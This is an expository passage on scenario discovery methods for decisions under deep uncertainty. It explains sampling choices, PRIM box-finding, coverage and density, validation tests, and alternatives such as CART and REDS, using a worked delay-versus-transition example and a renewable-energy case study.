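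The range of futures tested can change which plan looks better. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) cites an airport-planning experiment in which a fixed plan beat an adaptive one when the futures covered a narrow range of demand, but lost when the range was wide. A wide range is safer for finding failures, because a search can only find them in futures that have been tested.

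Treating the uncertain inputs as independent is another assumption. Floods on the Po and its tributaries are related, so Ciullo and colleagues used a copula, a statistical tool for drawing linked values, based on 29 years of simulated river flows. In the delay model, h and r might also be linked. A major war could raise the hazard and interrupt safety research, while strong international institutions might lower the hazard and speed up the research.

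Building the link into the sample makes the futures more realistic, but it can make the cause of failure harder to see. Suppose an analyst pairs the four hazards, from lowest to highest, with progress rates of 10, 5, 2 and 1 percent. With four values of V for each pair, the wait fails in 7 of 16 futures. All seven combine a high hazard with slow progress, so no algorithm could separate their effects. If the analyst reverses the pairing, so that high hazards go with fast progress, 6 of 16 fail, all with progress rates of 5 percent or more. A reader might conclude that fast safety progress makes waiting dangerous. Independent sampling avoids this confusion, but it includes some combinations that may be impossible. Analysts can remove those once they know what drives the failures.

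How many runs a study needs depends on the model and the algorithm. McPhail and colleagues found that water studies built around narrative scenarios generally use about three to nine scenarios, while those that sample futures numerically use about 100 to 15,000. *REDS* points out that PRIM, the usual search algorithm, has high variance, so two samples from the same ranges can produce noticeably different boxes. PRIM therefore needs a fairly large sample. When the model is slow to run, *REDS* trains a faster statistical model on the first runs and uses it to label many more futures. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* also uses a stand-in model, and chooses further runs based partly on the boxes it has already found.

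Some sets of futures are not random samples. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies by David Robalino and Robert Lempert (2000), who used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 plausible combinations of inputs as a proxy for a space too large to cover. Robalino and Lempert then searched the full space for counterexamples to their recommendations. In such a set, the proportion of futures in which a policy fails depends partly on which combinations the algorithm picked.

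### Whether counting futures hides probabilities

The 20-year wait fails in 28 of 64 futures, or 44 percent, but this share depends on which futures the analyst chose to test, so it should not be read as the probability of failure. If an analyst considered a 2 percent hazard far-fetched and tested 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1 percent instead, the 15 failures at 2 percent would disappear and the new value of 0.2 percent would add none. The total would fall from 28 to 13, making the policy look more than twice as safe even though the analyst had learned nothing new about the world.

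Critics conclude that the count contains a hidden probability judgment, and the arithmetic supports them. If a policy scores one point for each future in which it succeeds and none for each failure, and all 64 futures are equally likely, the expected score of the 20-year wait is 36/64, the share of futures in which it succeeds. Ranking policies by their number of successes is therefore the same as maximising expected value under the Laplace criterion, which treats every possible state as equally likely. This is awkward for the many RDM analysts who reject a single set of probabilities in such cases.

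Mogensen and Thorstad trace the problem to two earlier methods from which this one developed. In 1972 Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues measured the robustness of a first decision by the share of acceptable long-run plans that it keeps open. They acknowledged that their rule coincides with the Laplace criterion if every acceptable outcome is worth one and every other outcome zero. Martin Starr had proposed a different rule, the domain criterion, in 1966 because he thought a choice based on one assignment of probabilities was too sensitive to that assignment. The domain criterion gives every possible assignment equal weight and selects the option that is best under the most assignments.

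In a simplified version of the running example, the hazard is either 0.3 or 2 percent, r is 5 percent, and only safe arrival matters. Waiting 20 years gives an 87.2 percent chance of safe arrival at the lower hazard and 62.1 percent at the higher one. Going now gives 80 percent in both cases. Waiting is better if the probability of the higher hazard is below about 29 percent, which covers about 29 percent of the possible probability assignments. Going now is better for the other 71 percent, so the domain criterion selects it. Lempert has cited Starr's rule as an inspiration for RDM, though RDM is usually used to judge whether a policy is good enough rather than whether it is best. If good enough means at least a 70 percent chance of safe arrival, waiting qualifies as long as the probability of the higher hazard is no more than about 69 percent.

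This still requires a judgment, but at a higher level. The statistician L. J. Savage made the standard objection. If someone thinks every probability for the higher hazard, from zero to 100 percent, is equally likely to be correct, then their average, 50 percent, is that person's probability.

Mogensen and Thorstad reply on RDM's behalf that a measure of size is a probability only if it applies to a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. A set of probability functions need not be like that. Some philosophers hold that when the evidence is vague, the right response is an equally vague opinion, which only the whole set can represent. On this view, no member of the set is the correct one, so saying that a policy does well on most of the set does not imply that it will probably do well. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade. Measuring the set may appeal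 to us only because we secretly imagine that one member is correct. Writers on RDM also often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that there is something to know.

The reply does not work when the set contains states of the world, as in most scenario discovery studies, because exactly one state is true. In the delay model, the background hazard has an actual value, even if no one can discover it. Mogensen and Thorstad find the charge of implicitly assuming probabilities harder to answer here, and the running example gives no reason to disagree. The count of 28 out of 64 is an expected value under equal weights, and those weights come from whoever chose the grid.

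How much this matters depends on how the analyst uses the count. Many RDM studies assume scenario neutrality, which means that conclusions about robustness should not depend on how the analyst generated the futures, provided the sample is uniform and wide enough. In *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, Julianne Quinn and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on the Upper Colorado River, where hundreds of rights-holders compete for water. They compared samples centred on recent history, futures based on climate projections, futures based on reconstructions of the distant past, and a wide sample spanning all of these. The choice of sample changed which users appeared most robust and which factors seemed to matter most. A summary in the science magazine Eos adds that it could also change which factors planners decide to monitor.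 Reed (2020), in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery*, concludes that no strictly neutral design exists and that analysts should therefore try several.

Policy rankings may depend less on which futures are sampled than robustness scores do. McPhail and colleagues evaluated 4,611 ways of controlling pollution in an imaginary lake, using 300 sets of futures for each of three sampling patterns. Changing the pattern typically changed the robustness scores by more than 10 percent but had little effect on the ranking of the options. They caution that this may be specific to their case, and in the Po study the ranking did change. With uniform sampling, strengthening the levees ranked first for one flood-prone area, with an 81 percent chance of keeping damage below the threshold, against 75 percent for raising them. When Ciullo and colleagues tried 15 other assumptions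 about the water level at which a levee breaks, raising the levees ranked first under all of them.

They did this without running the flood model again. They gave each existing run a new weight based on how much more or less likely its inputs are under the new belief than in the original sample. The same calculation works for the 64 futures. Giving the four hazards probabilities of 40, 40, 15 and 5 percent, while keeping equal weights for r and V, lowers the estimated chance of failure from 44 to 20 percent. Other people can then see the probabilities and dispute them. The result is still only as accurate as those probabilities, and reweighting cannot account for a future that nobody included.

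The boundary between success and failure does not depend on the weights. With a very large V, the 20-year wait becomes worse than going now when the hazard exceeds 0.22 percent at r = 1 percent, 0.40 percent at r = 2 percent, 0.73 percent at r = 5 percent, and 0.98 percent at r = 10 percent. Reducing V to 1,000 years raises the limit at r = 5 percent from 0.73 to 0.85 percent. These limits follow from the equations and the failure criterion, so people who disagree about the likely hazard can still accept them. Any share of futures does depend on the weights, including the coverage and density figures that analysts use to judge a box.

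In a larger model the analyst has to estimate the boundary from the runs, so the choice of futures still has some influence. If every tested hazard is below 0.2 percent, the wait never fails and the search finds no boundary. A search algorithm that looks for a high share of failures can also draw its box in a different place when the sample changes. Ciullo and colleagues describe an earlier study that repeated one RDM analysis with four different input distributions. The search identified different critical parameters, with different ranges.

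## Finding the region of failure with PRIM

The results for the 64 futures fit in a small table, and a reader can find most of the pattern by eye. That stops working when a model has nine or 17 inputs. Most analysts then use PRIM, a general data analysis algorithm from Friedman and Fisher's *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* (1999). PRIM searches for regions of the inputs where the average output is much higher than elsewhere, and describes each region with simple rules. In scenario discovery, analysts score each failure as one and each success as zero, so the average output in a region is the share of its futures that fail.

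PRIM describes a region as a *box*, which is a set of lower or upper limits on one or more parameters, such as "h is at least 1 percent and V is at least 1,000 years". A future is inside the box only if it meets every limit. A parameter without a limit can take any value.

### How PRIM trims the futures

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a box that contains every future.
2. For each parameter, try removing a thin slice of futures with the lowest values, and then a slice with the highest values. With nine parameters, there are 18 possible trims.
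3. For each trim, calculate the share of failures among the futures that would be left. Keep the trim that leaves the highest share.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the smaller box until no trim raises the share or the box becomes too small.
5. Try moving the edges of the box outwards again, and keep any extension that does not lower the share of failures.

Steps 2 to 4 are called peeling, and the series of shrinking boxes they produce is the peeling trajectory. Step 5, called pasting, is useful because the algorithm chooses each trim without accounting for later ones, so an early cut may become unnecessary once other limits are in place. In practice, pasting often makes little difference. Arzamasov and Böhm (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, note that many comparisons of PRIM variants omit it, and they found no significant effect from doing so in their own experiments.

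The method is "patient" because each trim removes so little. The *peeling fraction* is the share of the futures still in the box that each trim removes. It is typically 5 to 10 percent, according to the manual for sdtoolkit's *sdprim*, a PRIM program that Benjamin Bryant wrote for scenario discovery. At 5 percent, PRIM needs 59 trims to shrink the box to less than a twentieth of the original futures. A method that halved the data at each step would need only five cuts, but one bad cut could discard half the failures and leave few steps in which to use the other parameters, whereas a bad trim in PRIM does much less damage.

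The drawback of thin slices is that they contain few runs. With 882 runs and a peeling fraction of 10 percent, the first slice holds 88 runs, but the twenty-first holds only about 11. Arzamasov and Böhm give the variance of the estimated share of failures in a slice as μ(1 − μ)/n, where μ is the true share and n is the number of randomly drawn runs in the slice. For a slice of 11 runs with a true share of one half, the typical error is about 15 percentage points, so late trims can follow chance patterns in the sample.

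A *minimum box size* limits this problem by stopping the trimming before the box holds too few futures. The default minimum is 5 percent of the runs in *prim* from EMA Workbench, a Python package for exploratory modelling, but 0.1 percent in sdtoolkit. For 882 runs, 0.1 percent is less than one run, which amounts to no minimum. An analyst who accepts the defaults may therefore get a much smaller final box from sdtoolkit than from EMA Workbench.

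The rule in step 3 also needs care when slices differ in size. When an input has categories instead of numbers, PRIM can only remove a whole category at a time. *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) gives an example with 110 runs, of which 30 are of interest, and two inputs, one with three categories and one continuous. The simple rule removes an entire category, including five of the 30 runs of interest, because this raises the average most. If the algorithm instead divides the rise in the average by the number of runs removed, it removes a thin slice from the continuous input.

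Friedman and Fisher had already suggested this more lenient rule. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tested it on 20,000 runs of a European energy system model with 46 uncertain factors of mixed types, and it gave better boxes than the simple rule. The two rules produced nearly identical results when all the inputs were continuous.

### Coverage, density and interpretability

Two numbers describe how well a box matches the failures:

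Density = failures in the box ÷ all futures in the box

Coverage = failures in the box ÷ all failures

In machine learning, density is called precision and coverage is called recall. A box with low density gives many false alarms because it includes futures in which the policy succeeds, while a box with low coverage misses many of the failures. Either measure is easy to raise alone. A box containing every future has 100 percent coverage, and a box containing only one failed future has 100 percent density. Getting both high at once is difficult because a trim that raises density usually also loses some failures.

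The third standard is *interpretability*, meaning how easily people can understand and use the description. It has no accepted formula. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, defined it only as decreasing when the number of boxes and limited parameters grows. Ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, note that researchers do not agree on what interpretability is, so analysts count the limited parameters as a substitute. They also cite scenario planner Peter Schwartz's 1997 advice to use no more than three or four regions, each based on two or three uncertainties.

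Counting a rule's parameters only partly measures how hard the rule is to use. In the delay model, a limit on the hazard and a limit on V each count as one parameter. People can discuss evidence about the hazard, but their views on V may depend on whether they think future generations should count. The lecture *Scenario discovery* reasonably calls interpretability "highly subjective".

PRIM optimizes only density. Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, points out that the analyst considers coverage and interpretability afterwards, when choosing a box from the trajectory of candidates PRIM produces. In making that choice, the analyst has to decide how many missed failures are acceptable in return for fewer false alarms.

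### Trimming the 64 futures by hand

The running example has three parameters, so there are six possible trims at each step. Each parameter has only four values, and a trim must remove at least one whole value. Each trim below therefore removes a quarter or a third of the box, far more than the 5 to 10 percent usual in practice.

The wait fails in 28 of the 64 futures, so the starting density is 44 percent. These are the options for the first trim:

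| Futures removed | Futures left | Failures left | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.1% | 48 | 28 | 58% |
| h = 2% | 48 | 13 | 27% |
| r = 1% | 48 | 19 | 40% |
| r = 10% | 48 | 23 | 48% |
| V = 100 | 48 | 25 | 52% |
| V = 100,000 | 48 | 19 | 40% |

Removing the lowest hazard gives the highest density and loses no failures. Among the 48 futures left, the best trim removes h = 0.3 percent, raising density to 81 percent and losing two failures. The closest alternative, removing V = 100, would have given a density of only 69 percent.

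The densities are closer in the next choice. Removing V = 100 gives a density of 96 percent and keeps 23 failures, while removing h = 1 percent would give 94 percent and keep only 15.

At this stage the box contains 24 futures and only one success, the future with h = 1 percent, r = 10 percent and V = 1,000. Three different trims would remove it: dropping h = 1 percent, r = 10 percent or V = 1,000. Each leaves a density of 100 percent, so the simple rule cannot separate them. They would leave 12, 18 and 16 failures respectively. A program that happened to pick the hazard trim would finish with a coverage of 43 percent instead of 64 percent. The more lenient rule settles the tie in favour of dropping r = 10 percent, because that removes the fewest futures for the same gain. The full trajectory is then:

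| Box | Futures | Failures | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 64 | 28 | 44% | 100% |
| h at least 0.3% | 48 | 28 | 58% | 100% |
| h at least 1% | 32 | 26 | 81% | 93% |
| h at least 1%, V at least 1,000 | 24 | 23 | 96% | 82% |
| h at least 1%, V at least 1,000, r at most 5% | 18 | 18 | 100% | 64% |

Pasting changes nothing here, because extending the last box in any direction would bring back at least one success and lower the density. If an extra trim had removed r = 5 percent, pasting would have restored it, because the six futures this brings back are all failures.

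PRIM never reverses a trim while peeling, so it may miss the best box. This example is small enough to check every possible box, which can't be done for a model with many inputs. Each parameter has ten possible ranges of neighbouring values, which makes 1,000 possible boxes. None of them has higher density than any of the four trimmed boxes without having lower coverage, or higher coverage without having lower density.

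### Choosing a box from the trajectory

Some programs choose a box for the analyst. By default, TMIP-EMAT, another exploratory modelling package, selects the last box on the trajectory, where density is highest. In the running example, that box has three limits and a coverage of 64 percent. That choice is hard to defend because the last trim discarded five failures to remove one success.

Sdtoolkit instead plots coverage against density and prompts the user to click on the boxes worth inspecting. The user can then remove individual limits and see how both measures change. For example, removing the limit on r from the final box lowers density by four points and raises coverage by 18. *Scenarios Emergent!* (Lempert, 2017) presents this as a way to combine computation with human judgement, with policymakers as well as analysts choosing among the candidate boxes. Ter Horst and colleagues observe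 that the algorithm has to produce results within seconds or tens of seconds if the two groups are to do this together in a meeting.

The best box depends on what people will do with the result. Someone who wants to know when the 20-year wait is safe from this kind of failure can use the box with h at least 0.3 percent. It has a low density, but no failure lies outside it. At a hazard of 0.1 percent, the wait is at least as good as going now in every future tested.

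The box with h at least 1 percent limits only h, so people can apply it without agreeing on the value of a successful transition. It captures 26 of the 28 failures. Its six false alarms include all four futures with h = 1 percent and V = 100. In those futures, people would gain nothing even from a successful transition, so there is no reason to hurry.

Adding the limit on V removes five of the six false alarms but adds three missed failures. The resulting box contains the futures where the background hazard is at least 1 percent a year and success is worth at least 1,000 years of life as it is now. Waiting 20 years is worse than going now in 23 of the 24 futures that meet both conditions. The box doesn't limit r, the rate of safety progress, so two people who accept both conditions can decide whether this wait beats going now without agreeing on whether r is 1 or 5 percent.

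The same box also has the highest f-score, the harmonic mean of density (precision) and coverage (recall). Its score is 88 percent, compared with 87 percent for the box with only the hazard limit and 78 percent for the last box on the trajectory. A one-point difference is a weak reason to add a second condition. The f-score also gives density and coverage equal weight, which suits few real decisions.

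During a delay, the choice between high coverage and high density depends on what society does when conditions enter the box. If it only starts a new study, high coverage is more useful, because a false alarm wastes some effort while a missed failure leaves society waiting when it should not. If society makes the transition at once, a false alarm leads to an irreversible step that it should have postponed. That calls for high density, and probably for further evidence before anyone acts. Analysts can reasonably use the same set of runs to define one box for monitoring and a stricter one for action.

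Because the grid is coarse, the limits in these boxes are only approximate. If V is very large and the analyst samples h and r evenly on logarithmic scales over the same ranges, every future with a hazard of at least 1 percent is a failure, but a box with that limit captures only about half of all failures. In the grid, the same rule captures eight of the nine failures at V = 100,000. The failures the box misses in the finer sample lie between the grid's values, mostly where progress is slow and the hazard is between 0.3 and 1 percent. Lowering the limit to 0.5 percent would give a coverage of about 87 percent and a density of about 85 percent. A coarse grid is good for learning the method, but its scores are high partly because of the futures it leaves out.

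### Searching again for the remaining failures

A single box may miss failures whose cause differs from that of the failures inside it. PRIM deals with this by *covering*, in which the analyst selects a box, removes the futures inside it, and runs the search again on the rest.

Suppose the analyst selects the box with h at least 1 percent and V at least 1,000. Removing its 24 futures leaves 40, of which five are failures, so the new search starts at a density of 12.5 percent. The search drops h = 0.1 percent, then h = 0.3 percent, then h = 1 percent, which leaves four futures, three of them failures. Dropping r = 10 percent removes the one success. The second box therefore contains only the three failures, with h = 2 percent, V = 100 and r at most 5 percent.

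Delay fails in this box because people facing a hazard of 2 percent can expect only 50 more years without the transition, so even a success worth 100 years is a reason to start it soon. But when r is 10 percent, waiting 20 years lowers the transition risk enough to justify the exposure to the hazard in the meantime.

The limit on V comes from the covering step, which had already removed the futures in the first box, including every future with a 2 percent hazard and a higher V. In the full set of 64 futures, the wait fails in all 12 with h = 2 percent and r at most 5 percent, whatever V is. An analyst can therefore drop the limit, as long as readers know that nine of those 12 failures are also in the first box.

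For the second search, EMA Workbench also offers a method that Guivarch and colleagues proposed in 2016. It keeps the futures from the first box but no longer counts their failures as cases of interest. In the running example, a box with h = 2 percent and r at most 5 percent would then have a density of only 25 percent, so the algorithm could raise the density by adding the limit on V. This method is better for finding boxes that do not overlap. Removing the futures can produce shorter rules, but the meaning of those rules depends on which box was found first.

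The two boxes contain 26 of the 28 failures and one success, for a coverage of 93 percent and a density of 96 percent. The single rule "h at least 1 percent" captures the same 26 failures but also six successes. The two boxes are therefore more precise, but their description is longer, with two alternatives joined by "or". The five extra successes under the single rule all have V = 100, so people who think a successful transition is worth thousands of years can use the simpler rule.

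The two failures still outside the boxes have h = 0.3 percent, r = 1 percent and V of at least 10,000 years. Progress is so slow that a 20-year wait lowers the transition risk only from 20 to about 16 percent, and the hazard during the wait cancels that gain. A third search could isolate these two futures, but a minimum box size of 5 percent of the original 64 futures, or 3.2 futures, would rule out a box of two. It would also rule out the final version of the second box, which contains three.

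These two failures matter even though they are few. If the four hazards have probabilities of 40, 40, 15 and 5 percent, as in the earlier reweighting example, these two futures account for a quarter of the total probability of failure, and the combined coverage of the two boxes falls from 93 to 75 percent. The two failures also point to a different remedy. Faster safety research could make the wait worthwhile in these futures, whereas the wait may be too long where the hazard is high, whatever researchers achieve.

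### The renewable-energy demonstration

Bryant and Lempert demonstrated scenario discovery in 2010 on a proposal to obtain 25 percent of American electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They wanted to know under what conditions the policy would be unacceptably expensive. They used an existing simulation to calculate its costs from assumptions about technology and consumer behaviour. Lempert (2008) explains in *Managing Risks of Aggressive Policies to Promote Technology Transitions* that a single estimate would have been inadequate because the policy depended on wide use of technologies not yet on the market, whose future costs are very hard to predict.

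The demonstration varied nine inputs with a Latin hypercube sample of 882 runs. Costs were too high in 89 runs (10 percent). Bryant later shared the data, and EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the analysis with a peeling fraction of 10 percent. Its figures differ slightly from those in the 2010 article because the programs have different rules for trimming and handling ties, but the main conclusions are the same.

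The trajectory ends with a box of 45 runs, all of them failures. It needs limits on six of the nine inputs and captures only 51 percent of the failures. Following Bryant and Lempert, the tutorial selects an earlier box with four limits:

| Input | Range tested | Limit in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of low-cost biomass | 450 to 1,000 million tons | At most 756 million tons |
| Price of extra biomass | $90 to $200 a ton | At least $150 a ton |
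| Elasticity of transport demand | −0.8 to −0.2 | At least −0.42 |
| Cost of producing biofuel | $67 to $134 a unit | At least $73 a unit |

This box holds 87 runs, of which 67 are failures, so its coverage is 75 percent and its density 77 percent. The limit on production cost excludes only a small part of the tested range and is not statistically significant. Dropping it adds eight runs, one of them a failure, which raises coverage to 76 percent and lowers density to 72 percent.

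The three remaining limits mean that the policy is likely to cost too much if cheap biomass is scarce, extra biomass is expensive, and drivers hardly reduce their fuel use when prices rise. An elasticity of −0.42 means that a 10 percent price increase reduces demand by about 4 percent. Under these three conditions, the policy failed about seven times as often as in the full sample. Describing this region did not require six other inputs, including oil supply and biofuel yield, though some of them may affect costs.

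Covering did not work as well. After the analyst removed the first box, 787 runs remained, including 21 failures. The best box in the second search reached only 35.4 percent, below the required 80 percent, so the program rejected it. The tutorial calls this value coverage, but no whole number of failures out of 21 gives 35.4 percent. The value matches a density of 17 failures in 48 runs. If so, the second box would have captured 17 of the 21 remaining failures, along with 31 runs that did not fail.

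Almost a quarter of the failures therefore had no usable description. This limits what planners can infer from being outside the first box, though it doesn't make the box wrong. About 2.7 percent of the runs outside it still failed, compared with 10 percent in the full sample. The 2.7 percent figure depends on the ranges and sampling the analysts chose.

Results also vary between outcomes of the same policy. Lempert's 2008 presentation describes a related RAND study of the renewable-energy proposal with 2,582 runs. In the fuel market, limits on two inputs identified one group of outcomes with 84 percent coverage and 83 percent density. Another group required limits on four inputs, with only 79 percent coverage and 57 percent density. The delay example's box compares well, with 82 percent coverage and 96 percent density, but it comes from a model with only three inputs and a coarse grid.

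## Checking the region and choosing another algorithm

PRIM found the box with h at least 1 percent and V at least 1,000 years by trying many cuts on 64 futures and keeping the ones that worked best on those same 64. Some cuts work only by luck. A rule is *overfitted* when it fits accidents of the sample as well as real features of the model, and so does worse on new runs. Most analysts do not know the true region of failure, so they cannot compare a box with it. We can work out that region in the delay model, so we can also use the example to test the methods.

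### The exact boundary

If V is very large, only safe arrival matters, and the 20-year wait fails when exp(−20h) × (1 − 0.2·exp(−20r)) is less than 0.8. Solving for h gives

h > (1/20) × ln((1 − 0.2·exp(−20r))/0.8)

Faster safety progress raises this limit, but never above 1.12 percent a year. At that hazard, society has an 80 percent chance of lasting 20 years, so waiting that long would be no better than going now, even if it removed all transition risk.

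For a smaller V, the years of ordinary life during the wait also affect the boundary, which a computer can find by trial and error. The table gives the highest hazard at which waiting 20 years is at least as good as going now.

| V (years) | r = 1% | r = 2% | r = 5% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.45% | 1.60% | 1.90% | 2.12% |
| 1,000 | 0.34% | 0.52% | 0.85% | 1.09% |
| Very large | 0.22% | 0.40% | 0.73% | 0.98% |

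The boundary is a curve and the sides of a box run parallel to the axes, so any box misses some failures or includes some successes. In the finer logarithmic sample described earlier, where V is very large, the best box without false alarms is "h at least 0.98 percent", which contains only 53 percent of the failures. Adding a box with h at least 0.74 percent and r at most 5 percent, and another with h at least 0.40 percent and r at most 2 percent, raises coverage to 82 percent. The three boxes form a staircase along the curve. More boxes would fit the curve better but make the rule longer.

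A few other models allow the same kind of check. Steinmann (2018), in *Behavior-Based Scenario Discovery*, applied PRIM to models of an insect population and an oscillating chemical reaction, where the boundaries between different kinds of behaviour can be derived mathematically. The boxes approximated those boundaries reasonably well. A third model, of shale gas, was too complex to derive them, which is the usual situation in policy work.

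### Resampling and quasi-p-values

Resampling shows whether the algorithm would limit the same inputs given slightly different runs. The analyst draws random subsets of the runs, repeats the search on each, and counts how often it limits each input. EMA Workbench does this ten times for the four-limit box from the renewable-energy study. The search limited biomass supply, biomass price and demand elasticity all ten times, production cost nine times, and biofuel yield and electricity co-production twice each. It never limited the other three inputs.

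That result separates the inputs clearly. Kwakkel gives an example of overfitting with the same nine inputs. Every input reappeared in 50 to 70 percent of the resamples when the comparison matched boxes by coverage, and in 80 to 100 percent when it matched them by density. Demand elasticity reappeared no more often than oil supply, so the box gave no reason to think that one mattered more than the other.

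A *quasi-p-value* tests one limit at a time. The analyst removes the limit and calculates how often random draws at the enlarged box's density would contain at least as many failures as the original box. The renewable-energy box has 67 failures in 87 runs. Removing its limit on production cost gives 68 failures in 95 runs, a density of 71.6 percent. If each of 87 runs had a 71.6 percent chance of failing, 67 or more would fail about 16 percent of the time, so the limit could easily be a product of luck.

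We can do the same for the limits that PRIM found in the 64 futures:

| Limit tested | Failures without it | Failures with it | Quasi-p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| h at least 1% | 25 of 48 | 23 of 24 | 0.000004 |
| V at least 1,000 | 26 of 32 | 23 of 24 | 0.045 |
| r at most 5%, added to the other two | 23 of 24 | 18 of 18 | 0.46 |

The limit on the hazard is very secure. The limit on r, which PRIM added in its last trim, is not, because chance would produce a box that pure almost half the time. The test shows that a limit on r adds little once the other two limits are in place. But r still affects the result. When V is very large, the exact boundary shows that the acceptable hazard more than quadruples as r rises from 1 to 10 percent.

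The value of 0.045 for V should be interpreted with some caution. PRIM tried several trims at each step and kept the best, so a low value is weaker evidence than it would be if someone had proposed the limit before seeing the runs. The test also assumes random draws, but the 64 futures are a complete grid.

Resampling and quasi-p-values can disagree, as they do on production cost. A chance pattern in the full sample can recur in many of its subsets. An input can also have a real effect that is too small to justify a longer rule. In either case, dropping the limit on that input is reasonable if coverage and density hardly change, as happened with production cost.

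### Fresh runs inside and outside the box

Both of these checks reuse the original runs. A stronger test draws new futures, runs the model on them, and measures the box again. The new runs inside the box show whether its density was exaggerated, and those outside show whether it missed failures.

The two-limit box from the running example does well on half of this test. In a large new sample, spread evenly on logarithmic scales over the same ranges of h, r and V, more than 99 percent of the futures inside the box fail, compared with 96 percent in the grid. But about a quarter of the futures outside it also fail, compared with an eighth in the grid. Coverage falls from 82 to about 42 percent, so the box misses most of the failures, largely because the grid had no hazards between 0.3 and 1 percent. An analyst who tested only futures inside the box would not have seen this drop in coverage.

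Scoring a method on the same runs it used to find its boxes can also lead analysts to choose the wrong method. *REDS* shows this with BestInterval, another box-finding algorithm, using 50 samples of 400 runs from a test function with 20 inputs. The untuned version looked better than a tuned one on the runs used to find the boxes, but the tuned version was better on 20,000 new runs. Several published comparisons of such algorithms used no independent test data.

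A box can also score slightly above average on new runs without being a real discovery. Arzamasov and Böhm gave PRIM and its variants runs of an electricity grid model with completely random labels. The resulting boxes still had densities of 57 to 64 percent on correctly labelled new runs, compared with 54 percent overall. The cases of interest lay towards the middle of the input ranges, so trimming almost any edge raised the density a little.

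The number of runs needed is harder to determine. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* measures sampling density as n^(1/k), where n is the number of runs and k the number of inputs, and cites a recommended value of at least 1.5 to 3. The renewable-energy study has a density of 2.1, and the 64 futures have a density of 4. With nine inputs, however, the recommended minimum could be anywhere from 38 to almost 20,000 runs. If the model is slow, it makes sense to place extra runs near the edges of a box, where they can change its limits.

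### Rules for slanted boundaries

Fresh runs may show that a box fits badly because the boundary is diagonal. In the delay model, a higher hazard is acceptable if progress is faster, and a single slanted rule can represent that tradeoff better than a box. With V very large and h and r in percent, the rule "h is greater than 0.24 × r^0.65" captures about 99 percent of the failures with a density of about 97 percent. The rule's boundary is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

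Dalal and colleagues (2013) produced slanted rules by rotating the axes before running PRIM. Their method, PCA-PRIM, uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The limits then apply to weighted combinations of inputs. Ter Horst and colleagues point out that this makes the result harder to interpret and works poorly with categorical inputs. PCA-PRIM also applies one rotation to all the data, so it cannot fit a boundary whose slope varies.

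The original tests of PCA-PRIM used eight invented data sets with five inputs and two with 15. When Arzamasov and Böhm rebuilt them from the published descriptions, three of the five-input sets did not match the published plots, and one of the 15-input sets contained no cases of interest. The idea behind PCA-PRIM is sound, but these tests are weak evidence that it will help in a particular study.

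Logistic regression is a more familiar way to get a slanted rule. It estimates the probability of failure from a weighted sum of the inputs, and the boundary is the line where that probability passes a chosen level. CEVE 421/521's *Exploratory Modeling & Scenario Discovery*, a course page, lists the method's readable coefficients and probabilities as strengths and its assumption of a straight boundary as a weakness. In the delay model, the analyst could make the boundary nearly straight by fitting the logarithms of h and r, but the method does not find this transformation automatically. The delay model involves no chance once the inputs are fixed, so an estimated failure probability of 30 percent near the line reflects the line's imperfect fit. Ter Horst and colleagues consider the merits of logistic regression relative to PRIM still unclear.

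People can discuss a hazard relative to the rate of progress without much difficulty, but a weighted sum with more inputs quickly becomes opaque. Ter Horst and colleagues give an example that combines economic growth, fuel prices and investment risk, each with its own weight. It is hard to say what a planner should watch for in such a sum.

### Classification trees

CART (Classification and Regression Trees) splits the futures in two at the value of one input that best separates failures from successes, then splits each part again. Each final region is a box. On the 64 futures, the first split falls between hazards of 0.3 and 1 percent. The next split on the high-hazard side separates V = 100 from the higher values, which gives the same box that PRIM found.

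The results differ more on the renewable-energy data, where CART, run in EMA Workbench, produces eight regions. The two densest regions together contain 130 runs and 74 of the 89 failures, which gives a coverage of 83 percent and a density of 57 percent. PRIM's box, which has three limits, has a coverage of 76 percent and a density of 72 percent. CART also isolates 46 runs with low biofuel yield, only one of which is a failure, and that split would be hard to defend to a planner.

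A tree describes the whole space, including the parts where the policy works. Three of the tree's eight regions contained no failures, and they held 618 of the 882 runs. Someone who wants to know when a policy is safe may find these regions more useful than a dense box of failures, provided new runs confirm that the policy works there.

### Wider searches and substitute models

PRIM can miss the best box. To reduce this risk, Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, run it many times, each time on a random resample of the runs and a random selection of inputs. They keep the boxes that no other box beats on both coverage and density. Arzamasov and Böhm object to the word "bagging" because it normally means averaging many models, and this method only selects among them. Selecting helps readers because each result is still an ordinary box. However,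 neighbouring boxes on the trade-off curve can come from separate searches, so they may limit different inputs.

Kwakkel goes further and treats coverage, density and the number of limited inputs as three simultaneous goals. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly alters and recombines candidate boxes, and rejects those whose limits fail the quasi-p-value test. On two data sets, it did slightly better than an improved way of using PRIM, which runs PRIM on every combination of the significant inputs, but it took much more computing. For the 64 futures, it could not improve on PRIM's box, since no possible box is better.

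*REDS* deals with a shortage of runs. In a small example by Arzamasov and Böhm, two of five inputs matter. With only 100 runs, about ten of them of interest, PRIM also limited inputs that had no effect. The few interesting runs did not fill the ranges of those inputs, leaving empty strips along the edges by chance, and PRIM cut them off.

Their remedy has four steps:

1. Train a statistical model, such as a random forest, on the runs already available.
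2. Draw a large number of new futures, typically 100,000.
3. Let the statistical model label each one as a failure or a success.
4. Run PRIM on the newly labelled futures.

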